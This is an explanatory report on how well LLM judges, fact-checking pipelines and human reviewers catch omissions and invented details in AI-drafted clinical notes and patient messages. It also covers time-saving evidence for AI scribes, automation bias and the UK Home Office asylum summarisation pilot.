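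The published version of VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' labels 93.2% of the time, according to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026). The highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. This is a good result for software, but it doesn't show that VeriFact is more accurate than a clinician. VeriFact was compared with the clinicians' majority vote, which is easier to agree with than another individual because it cancels out individual mistakes.

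VeriFact did worse on summaries that people had written. Chung and colleagues point out that clinicians also drew on bedside discussions and on notes missing from the dataset, so more of their statements lacked support in it. The same problem would arise with a scribe's note, and a scribe checker would have to use the transcript, because what a patient says for the first time today isn't yet in the record.

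HLTH also reports that VeriFact cannot detect omissions. The same is true of any other method that takes its claims, sentences or questions only from the draft, because it never checks for facts that the draft leaves out.

### Judges that read the whole note

An LLM judge that reads the transcript and the whole note could in principle detect both omissions and invented details, but some are instructed not to. Composo, where Fox and colleagues work, uses a judge with the instruction that omissions "are NOT errors".

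In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues tested what judges can detect when asked. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note, repaired to match a fact sheet, and a copy with one error. The copy omits a fact in 298 pairs and adds or alters one in 202. The main test used 495 of the pairs, from 112 consultations.

The eight judge designs were all the combinations of three choices:

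- The judge checks faithfulness only, or faithfulness and completeness.
- It answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10.
- It answers once, or eight times with the answers combined.

The same OpenAI model did the judging in every design, without extended reasoning. The main measure was whether the judge gave the flawed note a lower score than its clean twin:

**Paired discrimination** = share of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + half the share of ties

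A perfect judge gets 1, and a judge that guesses or always gives both notes the same score gets about 0.5. The judge that scored faithfulness and completeness once ranked 27% of the omission pairs correctly and tied on 63%, which gives 0.27 + 0.63 ÷ 2 = 0.585.

Paired discrimination across the eight designs was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The table shows four of the designs and how often each flagged a single note.

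| What the judge did | Paired, added or altered | Paired, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness and completeness, yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Faithfulness and completeness, score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Faithfulness and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

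The last column is the false-alarm rate, the share of error-free notes that a detector flags. A hospital has only one note per consultation and no error-free version to compare it with, so the last two columns are closer to how it would use a judge. The second judge in the table flagged 40% of the notes with omissions but also 32% of the error-free ones, so its flag is weak evidence that anything is missing.

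An outside dataset, MEDEC, supports the finding that judges detect wrong content. It consists of clinical texts in which physicians labelled the errors. The best of the eight designs detected 51% of the texts with errors, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. MEDEC has no omissions, and Fox and colleagues found no independent set of labelled omissions to use in the same way, so their omission results depend on their own fact sheets.

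Other researchers have mostly found the same weakness. Dahlberg and colleagues (2026), whom Fox and colleagues cite, studied AI notes and found that a judge responded about half as strongly to deletions as to modifications. Hussain and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in replies from mental-health chatbots, though their measure depends on how common each kind of error is.

### Why missing facts are hard to see

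An omission leaves no text to compare with the transcript, so the judge has to work out what the note should have included and then confirm that it is missing.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found this weakness outside medicine, in an apparently easier task. According to Fox and colleagues, models were given both an original document and an edited copy. They scored 86% to 99.5% at identifying insertions, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, but their scores fell by an average of 57% on deletions.

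The proposed cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to other pieces, because a gap contains no text for it to pick out. *AbsenceBench* found that models recovered much of the lost performance when a placeholder marked each deletion. This supports the explanation, but placeholders can't fix clinical notes, since anyone who knew where to put one would already have found the omission.

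Fox and colleagues' evidence is indirect, because they didn't examine the attention mechanism inside their judges. If the difficulty is that the judge has nothing to attend to, changing the question should help little, and giving the judge specific facts to look for should help more.

### Rewording, voting and prompt optimisation

Asking about completeness as well as faithfulness raised paired discrimination on omissions by about 0.05 on average, as did asking for a score instead of a yes or no. Asking eight times raised it slightly less, and much of that apparent benefit came from breaking ties.

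None of these changes made a flag on a single note much more informative. The same happened on MEDEC, where adding completeness to the instructions made the judge more likely to flag notes in general, raising detection from 88% to 97% but also false alarms from 53% to 73%. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when judges assessed the completeness of medical chatbots' answers. According to Fox and colleagues, those judges performed at or slightly above chance, and better prompts changed how often they flagged answers without helping them tell complete answers from incomplete ones.

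One wording change helped Composo's own judge catch more omissions, though it still missed about three quarters of them. With its original instructions, the judge caught 16%. When Fox and colleagues deleted the statement that omissions aren't errors, this fell to 13%, but when they added an explicit instruction to report important omissions, it rose to 26%. The false-alarm rate stayed at 12% throughout.

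The researchers then tried GEPA, a tool that has a language model study a prompt's mistakes and rewrite the prompt, then keeps the new version if it scores better. In their main attempt, GEPA learned from 45 consultations and used another 20 to decide which versions to keep. Its revised prompt for the best whole-note judge improved paired discrimination by only 0.004 on 47 unseen consultations. A revised prompt for checking individual facts scored 5.2 points higher than the original on the 20 selection consultations but 2.3 points lower on the unseen ones.

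An earlier GEPA run produced a prompt that instructed the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, but the judge had too little room for reasoning to do this. Prompt optimisation may therefore have failed as much because of the limits under which the prompts ran as because of the prompts themselves.

### Listing the facts, then checking each one

Fox and colleagues separately built a pipeline, a series of model calls, that follows the same procedure:

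1. One call lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, about 39 on average, without seeing the note.
2. A second call removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. The checker looks for each remaining fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent. A further call rechecks the facts marked absent.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

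The last step, flagging a note if any critical fact is absent, caught 20.6% of notes with an omission on the 47 unseen consultations. Flagging notes with a low share of facts present caught only 7.6%, with the same verdicts and the same false-alarm rate. The share works less well because one missing fact among 38 barely changes it. It averaged 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission.

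On the full test set, the pipeline flagged 24.6% of the notes that had an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. It caught 39.7% of the critical omissions. Each flag includes the missing fact, such as a clindamycin allergy, so a doctor can check the note for it without rereading everything.

The GEPA prompt could do the listing and checking in a single call once the model had room to reason. It scored most clean notes exactly 10 out of 10, so the researchers treated any lower score as a flag. When two of three runs had to agree, it caught 36.9% of notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. A call cost about $0.05, compared with $0.45 for the pipeline, but the doctor gets only a number, with no indication of what is missing.

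The list explains only part of the improvement. On the unseen consultations, a judge that scored each note as a whole had a paired discrimination of 0.57 on omissions. This rose to 0.63 when the judge received the pipeline's list but still gave one overall score. A simpler version of the pipeline, which judged each fact separately, reached 0.79.

The pipeline resembles the method that built the test, since both list facts from the transcript, so it might do well because both favour the same kinds of facts. Two results weaken this explanation. A different fact-checking method, with its own prompts and a different model listing the facts, did about as well on the same pairs. And on ten notes where the pipeline and the best whole-note judge disagreed, a physician who didn't know which verdict came from which system agreed with the pipeline every time. However, the physician was one of the researchers.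 The same physician also blindly rated ten other facts that had triggered flags, and judged only one critical at first, then six after reviewing the context.

The pipeline is poor at detecting wrong content. An invented examination doesn't remove any fact from the note, so it can pass a check for missing facts. A hospital using the pipeline would also need a faithfulness judge. The single prompt detects added or altered content well, with a paired discrimination of 0.98.

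The basic method is older than this study. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) listed the facts in a medical dialogue and had a language model find the ones missing from the note. According to *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), *MED-OMIT* weighted each missing fact by how much it changed a simulated list of possible diagnoses. Omitting a fever might matter a great deal under that rule, but omitting a follow-up appointment probably wouldn't.

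Language models judge summaries much better when clinicians list the facts to check. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), clinicians chose the key facts for hospital cases, and several language models voted on whether each fact appeared in a summary. The models' results agreed with those of a seven-physician panel at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single expert. This is strong evidence that models can check whether a summary contains a given fact, but clinicians had already done the harder task of choosing the facts.

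### What this would mean for 1,000 notes

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 AI notes and 154 of them have an omission, the same proportion as in the three-scribe census. If the benchmark's rates held, the results would be:

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Other notes flagged | Notes with an omission missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best whole-note judge | 13 | 55 | 141 | 19% |
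| Pipeline | 38 | 23 | 116 | 62% |
| Single prompt | 57 | 52 | 97 | 52% |

The pipeline would correctly flag about 38 of the 154 notes with omissions (24.6%) and wrongly flag about 23 of the other 846 (2.7%), so most of its flags would be worth a doctor's time. The larger problem is the 939 notes it doesn't flag, because 116 of them, or 12%, would still have an omission, compared with 15% before any checking and 11% with the single prompt. A doctor who read an unflagged note less carefully would be relying on a small reduction in risk.

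The benchmark's rates didn't hold when Fox and colleagues ran the methods on 261 notes from the commercial scribes. Of these notes, 87 had a confirmed omission and 174 had no confirmed error.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Notes with no confirmed error flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best whole-note judge | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 85.1% | 44.2% |

On the same 1,000 notes, the single prompt would now find 131 of the 154 omissions but flag about 505 notes in total. Each flawed note in the benchmark lacks one fact, while real notes tend to lack several. The pipeline marked an average of 2.0 facts as missing from each real note, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark.

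Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct. The 174 notes had no confirmed omissions under the census's strict count, which excluded most suspected omissions, so they may still have been incomplete. When the pipeline flagged a note with a confirmed omission, it named that omission about three quarters of the time.

A stricter threshold, flagging only scores below 8, made the single prompt usable again. It caught 32% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. But the researchers chose this threshold using the same notes they tested it on, so it may do worse on new ones. At the original threshold, the false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across scribes. A hospital would therefore need to set the threshold using checked notes from its own scribe, and probably set it again after a major update.

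### Systems that learn which facts matter

CARE, the system that Bedi and colleagues built, highlights individual sentences rather than judging the whole note. It marks unsupported sentences in the summary and, separately, important sentences in the source that the summary seems to have left out. The user chooses an acceptable level of risk, and the software uses labelled examples to set its thresholds accordingly.

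With the target for missed omissions set at 15%, CARE found 89% of the omissions in summaries of the ACI-Bench consultations. That is much higher than the pipeline's 24.6%, but CARE highlighted 29% of the transcript to achieve it, or about 15 sentences per consultation. Based on the published averages, roughly a third of those sentences would be real omissions. For long hospital records, CARE had to highlight more than 60% of the source, so a reader would still have to read most of the record.

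In a small check, CARE also flagged 73 of the 83 sentences (88%) that clinicians had marked as hallucinations. How well it caught omissions depended on which clinician labeled them. In the ACI-Bench summaries, CARE failed to highlight 7% of the omissions labeled by one clinician and 21% of those labeled by another, and the 21% rate is above the target.

In a trial with three clinicians, CARE and the clinicians together identified 79% of the omissions, compared with 50% for clinicians alone. The 79% includes every omission that CARE highlighted, whether or not the clinician acted on it.

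OmitEHR, a system by Lin and colleagues, checks AI summaries of hospital stays for omissions. A model trained on what clinicians included in thousands of past summaries ranks the sentences in a new patient's record by importance. A language model then checks whether the top 100 appear in the AI summary, and those that don't become candidate omissions.

Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 patients without knowing which system had produced them. At least one clinician confirmed 56.4% of OmitEHR's candidates, compared with 33.2% of those from a pipeline in which a language model judged importance. Both clinicians confirmed 28.4% of OmitEHR's candidates and 6.8% of the other pipeline's. The two systems used the same model to check whether a fact was in the summary, so the difference comes from how they chose the important facts.

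These percentages show how often a candidate omission was real, not what share of all omissions the system found. Lin and colleagues didn't have clinicians search the full records, which averaged about 580 sentences. They also didn't include false candidates to test whether the clinicians agreed too readily.

Adapting OmitEHR to scribes would require many transcripts paired with notes written by clinicians. The model could also learn clinicians' bad habits. If doctors often leave advice on stopping smoking out of their notes, as older comparisons with recordings found, the model may treat such advice as unimportant.

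### Newer models and more reasoning

The weak results for whole-note judges come from a model that Fox and colleagues ran without extended reasoning, to match the budgets they consider typical in practice. They then gave several prompts more room to reason, using the pairs from the 47 unseen consultations:

| Judge | Paired, omissions: no extended reasoning | Paired, omissions: high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
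| Faithfulness and completeness, one score | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| The same, with the pipeline's list of facts | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| Handwritten omission prompt with eight examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| GEPA prompt | 0.546 | 0.669 |

With more reasoning, the plain judge's score rose about halfway to that of the simpler pipeline, which scored 0.786 without extra reasoning. But the judge also got better at detecting added and altered content, so the gap between its detection of those errors and its detection of omissions grew. The comparison used only 20 pairs with added or altered content, so the size of the change is uncertain.

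Changing the model helped more with detecting omissions. With a single plain request for a score, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 20% of notes with an omission at a false-alarm rate of 2%, while the original model caught 5% at a false-alarm rate of 6%. Gemini could not run with reasoning switched off, so the improvement may come from the model, the reasoning or both. When Gemini did the checking on the unseen consultations, the pipeline had only a small advantage over the single request, catching 22% of notes with an omission compared with 16.5% at the same false-alarm rate. Gemini was still much worse at detecting omissions than wrong content.

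Reasoning doesn't help with every clinical task. Wu and colleagues tested 95 models on 87 tasks involving clinical text and found that asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average scores of 82 of the models. Stronger models lost less. This is a reason to test a reasoning judge before using it, but it doesn't show that one will fail, because the models are now old and the tasks didn't include judging omissions.

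Neither reasoning nor a newer model solved the problem of notes that omit the main statement of a fact but repeat the fact elsewhere. In the full test, the pipeline caught none of the 57 notes with this error, and the single prompt caught four. The repeated fact is usually under a different heading, so Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they haven't tested this.

None of these experiments used models released since August 2026. The benchmark is public, so anyone can run a newer judge on it, although developers can also train on its 500 pairs.

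## What reviewers catch before signing, and how long it takes

Hospitals buy AI scribes largely to save doctors' time, but the more thoroughly a doctor checks each draft, the less time the scribe saves.

### How much time scribes save

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or no AI scribe for two months. Physicians with Nabla cut their time on notes by 9.5% relative to the control group. The difference for DAX was 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance. EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* reports savings of 23 seconds per note for Nabla and 5 seconds for DAX.

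Those averages include many notes physicians wrote without the scribe, since they used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from visits with Nabla, it would be about 78 seconds per visit.

A second randomised trial, with 66 practitioners, found a saving of about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day, according to Consultant360. In a post reproduced by OncoDaily, Karandeep Singh of UC San Diego Health put the range across the two trials at 7 to 22 minutes a day. He warned that even some of these figures may be too high, because they come from activity logs in the electronic record.

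*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), a much larger observational study, compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe with 6,772 who didn't, at five US academic centres. Scribes were associated with 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care, a drop of about 10%. The reduction was 27.3 minutes for clinicians who used the scribe in at least half their visits. Most of the clinicians with a scribe had chosen to have one, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

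Studies without a comparison group can overstate the time saved. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users' time on notes fell by 30 seconds per visit, from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes. Non-users' time also fell, from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes, so the reduction was only 12 seconds greater for scribe users.

Doctors can report larger time savings than logs show. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, the logs showed that frequent users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, while most physicians surveyed said they saved hours each week. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the survey asked about work outside clinic hours and included less frequent users.

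### How much of that time goes on checking

These studies measure documentation time, which combines reading the draft with typing and editing. An activity log may record only that a note was open, even if the doctor was doing something else. It could also miss checking the doctor does in the scribe's own app before copying the note into the patient's file.

Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026) had observers sit in on 169 consultations with nine clinicians in Singapore instead of relying on logs for *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*. Documentation took 4.5 minutes per visit with the scribe and 5.3 minutes without it. The 4.5 minutes included waiting for the draft, reviewing and editing it, and copying it into the record, but the observers didn't time these steps separately. Total time per patient didn't change significantly.

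In the five-centre US study, total time in the electronic record fell by 13.4 minutes, less than the 16.0 minutes saved on documentation. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have spent some of the difference reviewing documentation for accuracy, or answering messages and dealing with test results, but they didn't measure which.

O'Kane and colleagues cite a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. The Singapore clinicians spent that long on all their documentation when they used a scribe. Doctors in clinic probably check faster than the simulation's participants did, though the drafts and tasks also differed.

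Reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients can also take up the time the drafts save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 2026 study of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers found that AI replies were often too long, failed to ask follow-up questions or included irrelevant details. One draft reply to a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea said that her medication might require a change of diet. The physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

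The Dartmouth researchers measured how much of a draft's text physicians would change, and left editing time to future work. They still conclude that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply from scratch. Tim Burdick, a family physician on the team, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft needs to be at least 70% usable before it helps much.

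Other evidence on messages suggests that the time savings are small. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply in a New York study. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), staff at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts. The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more text to review.

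### What a full check would cost

Official guidance calls for a nearly full check. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of guidance on scribes, quotes one document that requires the clinician to confirm that the captured information is "true, accurate, and complete". The most direct way to confirm this is to read the whole transcript alongside the draft.

If a consultation lasts 11 minutes, about the average in Singapore, and people speak 150 words a minute, the transcript would have about 1,650 words. A doctor who reads 240 words a minute would need almost seven minutes to read it, not counting time for corrections.

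| Estimate of the saving | Time saved per note | Cost of a full check, compared with the saving | Share of the transcript the doctor could read in the time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nabla, averaged over all notes | 23 seconds | 18 times | 6% |
| Nabla, if only scribe visits saved time | 78 seconds | 5 times | 19% |
| Singapore | 48 seconds | 9 times | 12% |

On the same assumptions, the 16 minutes saved in the five-centre study would be enough for about two full checks in an eight-hour day, and the 27 minutes that frequent users saved would be enough for four.

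A full check would add somewhat less time than this. The measured savings already allow for whatever checking doctors do now, and a full check would replace some of it. A doctor who was at the visit can also skim familiar parts of the transcript. But skimming would have to be many times faster than normal reading to preserve the saving, so hospitals can't expect doctors to do a full check and still save time.

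Doctors may still value a scribe that saves no time. In the trial by Lukac and colleagues, doctors with either scribe reported less exhaustion, although these were secondary results that need confirmation. They also reported noticing clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", but the survey can't show how many they missed.

### The test with planted errors

Researchers can measure what reviewers miss by putting known errors into drafts and counting how many the reviewers correct. Biro, who audited two scribes, also led a 2025 study of this kind in *npj Digital Medicine* on AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 simulated messages, each with a draft reply they could edit before "sending" it.

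Four of the drafts contained an error, as Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports:

- One misspelled the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. On average, physicians missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician caught all four.

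Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least four physicians per draft read it closely enough to edit something else but still left the error in.

In a survey after the task, 90% of the physicians nevertheless said they trusted the AI's performance, 75% said the drafts were safe to use and 70% said the drafts were accurate.

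The miss rates are imprecise because only 20 physicians took part, all from one hospital system. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the true rate could plausibly be from 43% to 82%. The patients were also fictitious, and a physician might read more carefully when a real child could be in danger.

These were messages, not visit notes, and errors in notes could be easier or harder to catch. They could be easier because a doctor who signs a note took part in the conversation and may notice that an invented symptom doesn't match what they remember. They could be harder because a doctor with a scribe has a longer text to check and may have no recording or transcript, while the physicians in the message study had the patient's words in front of them and a short reply to check. The serious errors in the messages were also errors of medical judgment, which a physician could recognise without having met the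 patient, but medical knowledge alone would not reveal that a note omits an allergy.

No published study appears to have planted errors in scribe notes and counted how many the signing doctors corrected. The catch rate for visit notes, the share of draft errors that the reviewer corrects before signing, is therefore unknown.

The closest evidence is mixed. In the trial of CARE, the software that highlights possible errors, clinicians working without it found only half the omissions in AI summaries. But O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of notes produced by speech recognition, in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition errors may be easier to catch, because a misheard word often makes a sentence read oddly, while a language model's omission or invention usually doesn't.

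### Why people accept wrong suggestions

The clearest estimate of automation bias in medicine comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong.

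| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right. It helped much more when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of those cases right.

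The figures compare how radiologists did with correct and incorrect AI suggestions, so they don't show how well the same radiologists would have done alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) treats findings from simulated reading experiments as signals that need further testing. It also reviews an eye-tracking study in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. In a separate trial, physicians trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice from a language model.

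Sánchez also describes a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in which AI support raised cancer detection at screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. Automation bias affects the cases where the AI is wrong, so evidence of it doesn't show that AI assistance does more harm than good. The overall result depends on how common those cases are.

A scribe that is usually right may make checking worse, because a doctor who rarely finds an error has less reason to keep looking. Biro's team suggested this as one explanation for their results, since most of the drafts in their study had no error. In the UC Davis pilot, 5.3% of drafts contained a potentially serious error. At that rate, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day would get about one such draft a day. If the error rate fell to a tenth of that, the doctor would get one about every two weeks.

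Better drafts could therefore improve signed records by less than expected. The share of serious errors that doctors catch is unknown, so the catch rates in this example are made up. If 5.3% of drafts have a serious error and doctors catch half of these errors, about 2.7% of signed records still have one. If a better scribe halved the rate in drafts but doctors then caught only a fifth of the errors, about 2.1% of signed records would have one, only about 20% fewer than before.

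Fluent text may also discourage checking, as Kuhn argues. But the message study didn't compare fluent drafts with clumsy ones, so it can't show how much fluency contributed.

Spotting an omission depends on remembering the visit, so it gets harder if the doctor signs several notes together at the end of a busy day. The draft may even replace the doctor's memory of the visit, since a list of symptoms that looks complete gives the doctor no reason to try to recall others.

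### What editing rates can and can't prove

Editing rates are an imperfect substitute for catch rates, but vendors can easily measure them. Taylor and colleagues report that, in vendor-supplied data on 960 notes at UC Davis, physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited and changed a median of 9.0% of the words, with averages for individual physicians ranging from 1.9% to 69.3%.

Physicians may have checked the notes they didn't edit. In the pilot's separate quality ratings, 68% of drafts had no errors beyond negligible ones, so all 143 unedited notes could have been good drafts that a physician read carefully and approved. But if physicians left drafts unedited regardless of quality, about eight of the 143 would have contained a potentially serious error. The published figures don't show which errors were in which unedited notes, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

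Editing a note doesn't necessarily correct its errors either, as the message study showed. The number of words changed also doesn't show how important the changes are. In a 400-word note, a median amount of editing would change 36 words. A doctor could change all 36 for style and miss the one wrong word that turns a reported drug allergy into a denial of one. Another doctor could correct only that word, for an editing rate of 0.25%.

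Much of the editing seems to be about style and specialty conventions. In interviews for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians said they corrected errors and restored missing details, but also rewrote text to suit their specialty. Some used the scribe only for the sections they trusted. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) examined changes in everyday and clinical terms. When it grouped clinicians or notes by editing pattern, 13.5% fell into a cluster with far heavier changes, probably because clinicians restructured whole drafts.

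*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared 62,811 sections of AI drafts with the final versions. Clinicians deleted 216,199 sentences and added 165,939, or about 3.4 deletions and 2.6 additions per section. Some of the additions must have restored information the drafts had left out. Others may have recorded examination findings that the AI scribe couldn't have known because nobody said them aloud.

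Sorting edits by purpose would be more informative. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) splits the changes in each note into "atomic edits", the smallest changes that each serve a single purpose. A corrected dose and a reworded sentence would then count as separate edits, however many words each involved. But even a perfect classification would cover only what doctors changed. To find out what they missed, an auditor has to know which errors were in the draft.

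Editing rates are more useful for spotting changes over time. Taylor and colleagues propose tracking the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes for signs that physicians have become less vigilant. A fall in editing could also mean that the scribe has improved, so a hospital would need to check a sample of notes to find out which.

### Ways to make checking easier

Some scribes could link each sentence in the draft to the relevant part of the recording or transcript, which would make a suspicious dose much quicker to check. Checking everything would still be slow. Playing a ten-second clip for each of the 18 statements in the earlier worked example would take three minutes, several times the saving measured in Singapore. The links also depend on a stored recording or transcript, and the Singapore scribe doesn't store audio. Links would do little to reveal omissions, because an omitted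 fact has no sentence to link from.

Highlighting uncertain passages would direct the doctor's attention to a few places. O'Kane and colleagues list uncertainty flags and automatic warnings about omissions as possible future features. But doctors might read the unmarked text less carefully. In the benchmark of omission detectors, the detectors failed to flag most notes with a missing fact, and the mammography research suggests that people do worse when the AI fails to mark a problem. A trial would therefore have to count both the errors that doctors catch with the highlights and those they miss in unhighlighted text.

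Another approach is for doctors to record their own impression before seeing the draft. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, 2026), 104 first-year medical students at Yale each wrote a note on a simulated visit. Of these, 47 volunteered to read an AI note on the same visit and then submit a "hybrid" note that drew on both. Trained raters scored both versions without knowing which notes were hybrids.

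The AI notes made little difference to quality, and 55% of the volunteers agreed that the AI note had left out important details. This suggests that students who had already written their own note could judge the AI note critically. But scores for the chief complaint, the patient's main reason for the visit, fell slightly, and the number of fully acceptable entries dropped from 21 to 16. Only eight of the 47 AI notes gave the duration of the symptoms in that section, and Talwalkar thinks their brevity probably caused the decline. Some students may therefore have copied the AI's omission even though they had written their own version first.

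No group saw the AI note first, so the study can't show whether writing first protects against automation bias. It also scored overall quality instead of counting the errors that students accepted. Nine of the 12 students with the weakest original notes improved, while eight students in the top quarter got worse. Some of this is probably chance, since unusually low and high scores tend to move towards the average when people repeat a task.

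Writing a full note first would also defeat the purpose of a scribe. A doctor could instead jot down the diagnosis, changes to medicines, allergies and follow-up, then check the draft against that list for omissions. This might take less than a minute. The idea is reasonable to test, but the Yale results don't show that it works.

An attestation box requires the doctor to confirm they have reviewed the draft. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes an attestation section in the scribe template used by Stanford's emergency department, but doesn't test its effect on errors. A doctor can tick a box without reading the note, and the physicians in the message study would probably have ticked one in good faith. Attestation makes it clear who is responsible, but there is little reason to expect it to improve the review by itself.

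Shorter drafts would give doctors less to read. In *Editing with AI* (2025), a study of AI answers to patients' questions, one doctor complained of "a maze of information in the AI answers". Doctors still caught some errors, including a draft that told a patient to fast for six hours before surgery, when cataract surgery typically requires only two. O'Kane and colleagues note that several studies of AI scribes found longer notes even as doctors spent less time on them, so doctors may be signing more text with less scrutiny.

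Shortening a note can also remove something the record needs. In the Yale study, 79% of students found the AI note more concise than their own, but more than half said it lacked important details. Removing repetition may be a better way to shorten drafts, although a repeated fact can give a hurried reader a second chance to see it. The Dartmouth researchers instead adapted drafts to individual physicians' ways of writing, which they say reduced editing by 26%. Less editing is useful if the drafts are right, but physicians might also edit less because errors are harder to notice in text that sounds like their own.

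### Doctors also make mistakes without a scribe

Defenders of scribes can reply that unaided notes also contain many errors. The actors who secretly recorded their visits found about four omissions and two false findings per note, none of them planted. O'Kane and colleagues cite a nursing study in which staff failed to document 50.5% of the patient problems they had discussed aloud. A scribe whose errors the doctor only partly corrects could still produce a better record than a tired doctor working from memory.

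This is a strong argument against requiring signed AI notes to be perfect. It doesn't show that they are better than notes doctors write unaided, because most comparisons used unedited drafts and their results conflict. A fair test would compare signed AI notes with notes that doctors wrote unaided under the same time pressure, and check both against recordings.

The type of error matters as well as the total. In a direct comparison cited by O'Kane and colleagues, AI omitted less than clinicians did but added more hallucinations and unnecessary detail. If a doctor forgets to document an examination, the next clinician may notice the gap and ask about it or repeat the examination. If an AI scribe invents a normal result and the doctor signs it, the next clinician has no reason to check.

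## Police reports, asylum interviews and court records

Doctors and patients usually want the same thing from a medical note, but police reports and asylum interviews often concern disputed events. Officials use these records as evidence to prosecute people or refuse claims. A small change in wording can decide such a case, and the person who approves the text may prefer one version of events.

### The Home Office pilot

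Caseworkers at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, decide asylum claims. They rely on a transcript of the applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The ministry's Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to summarise the transcript. Caseworkers still have the transcript, so unlike users of some medical scribes, they can check the summary against a full record.

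The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in the same two offices in 2024. In the first, 60 caseworkers had the tool and 15 did not. In the second, 45 had it and 15 did not. In total, caseworkers with the tool logged 334 cases and those without it logged 95.

Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information. The evaluation doesn't split the 9% into omissions, distortions and invented details, or define how bad a summary had to be to be removed.

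Caseworkers with the tool spent 23 fewer minutes per transcript than the comparison group, a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The caseworkers reported these times themselves, and the saving doesn't appear to account for the time specialists spent screening the summaries. Some caseworkers said they saved very little time because the summaries gave no references to the transcript. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot technically simple.

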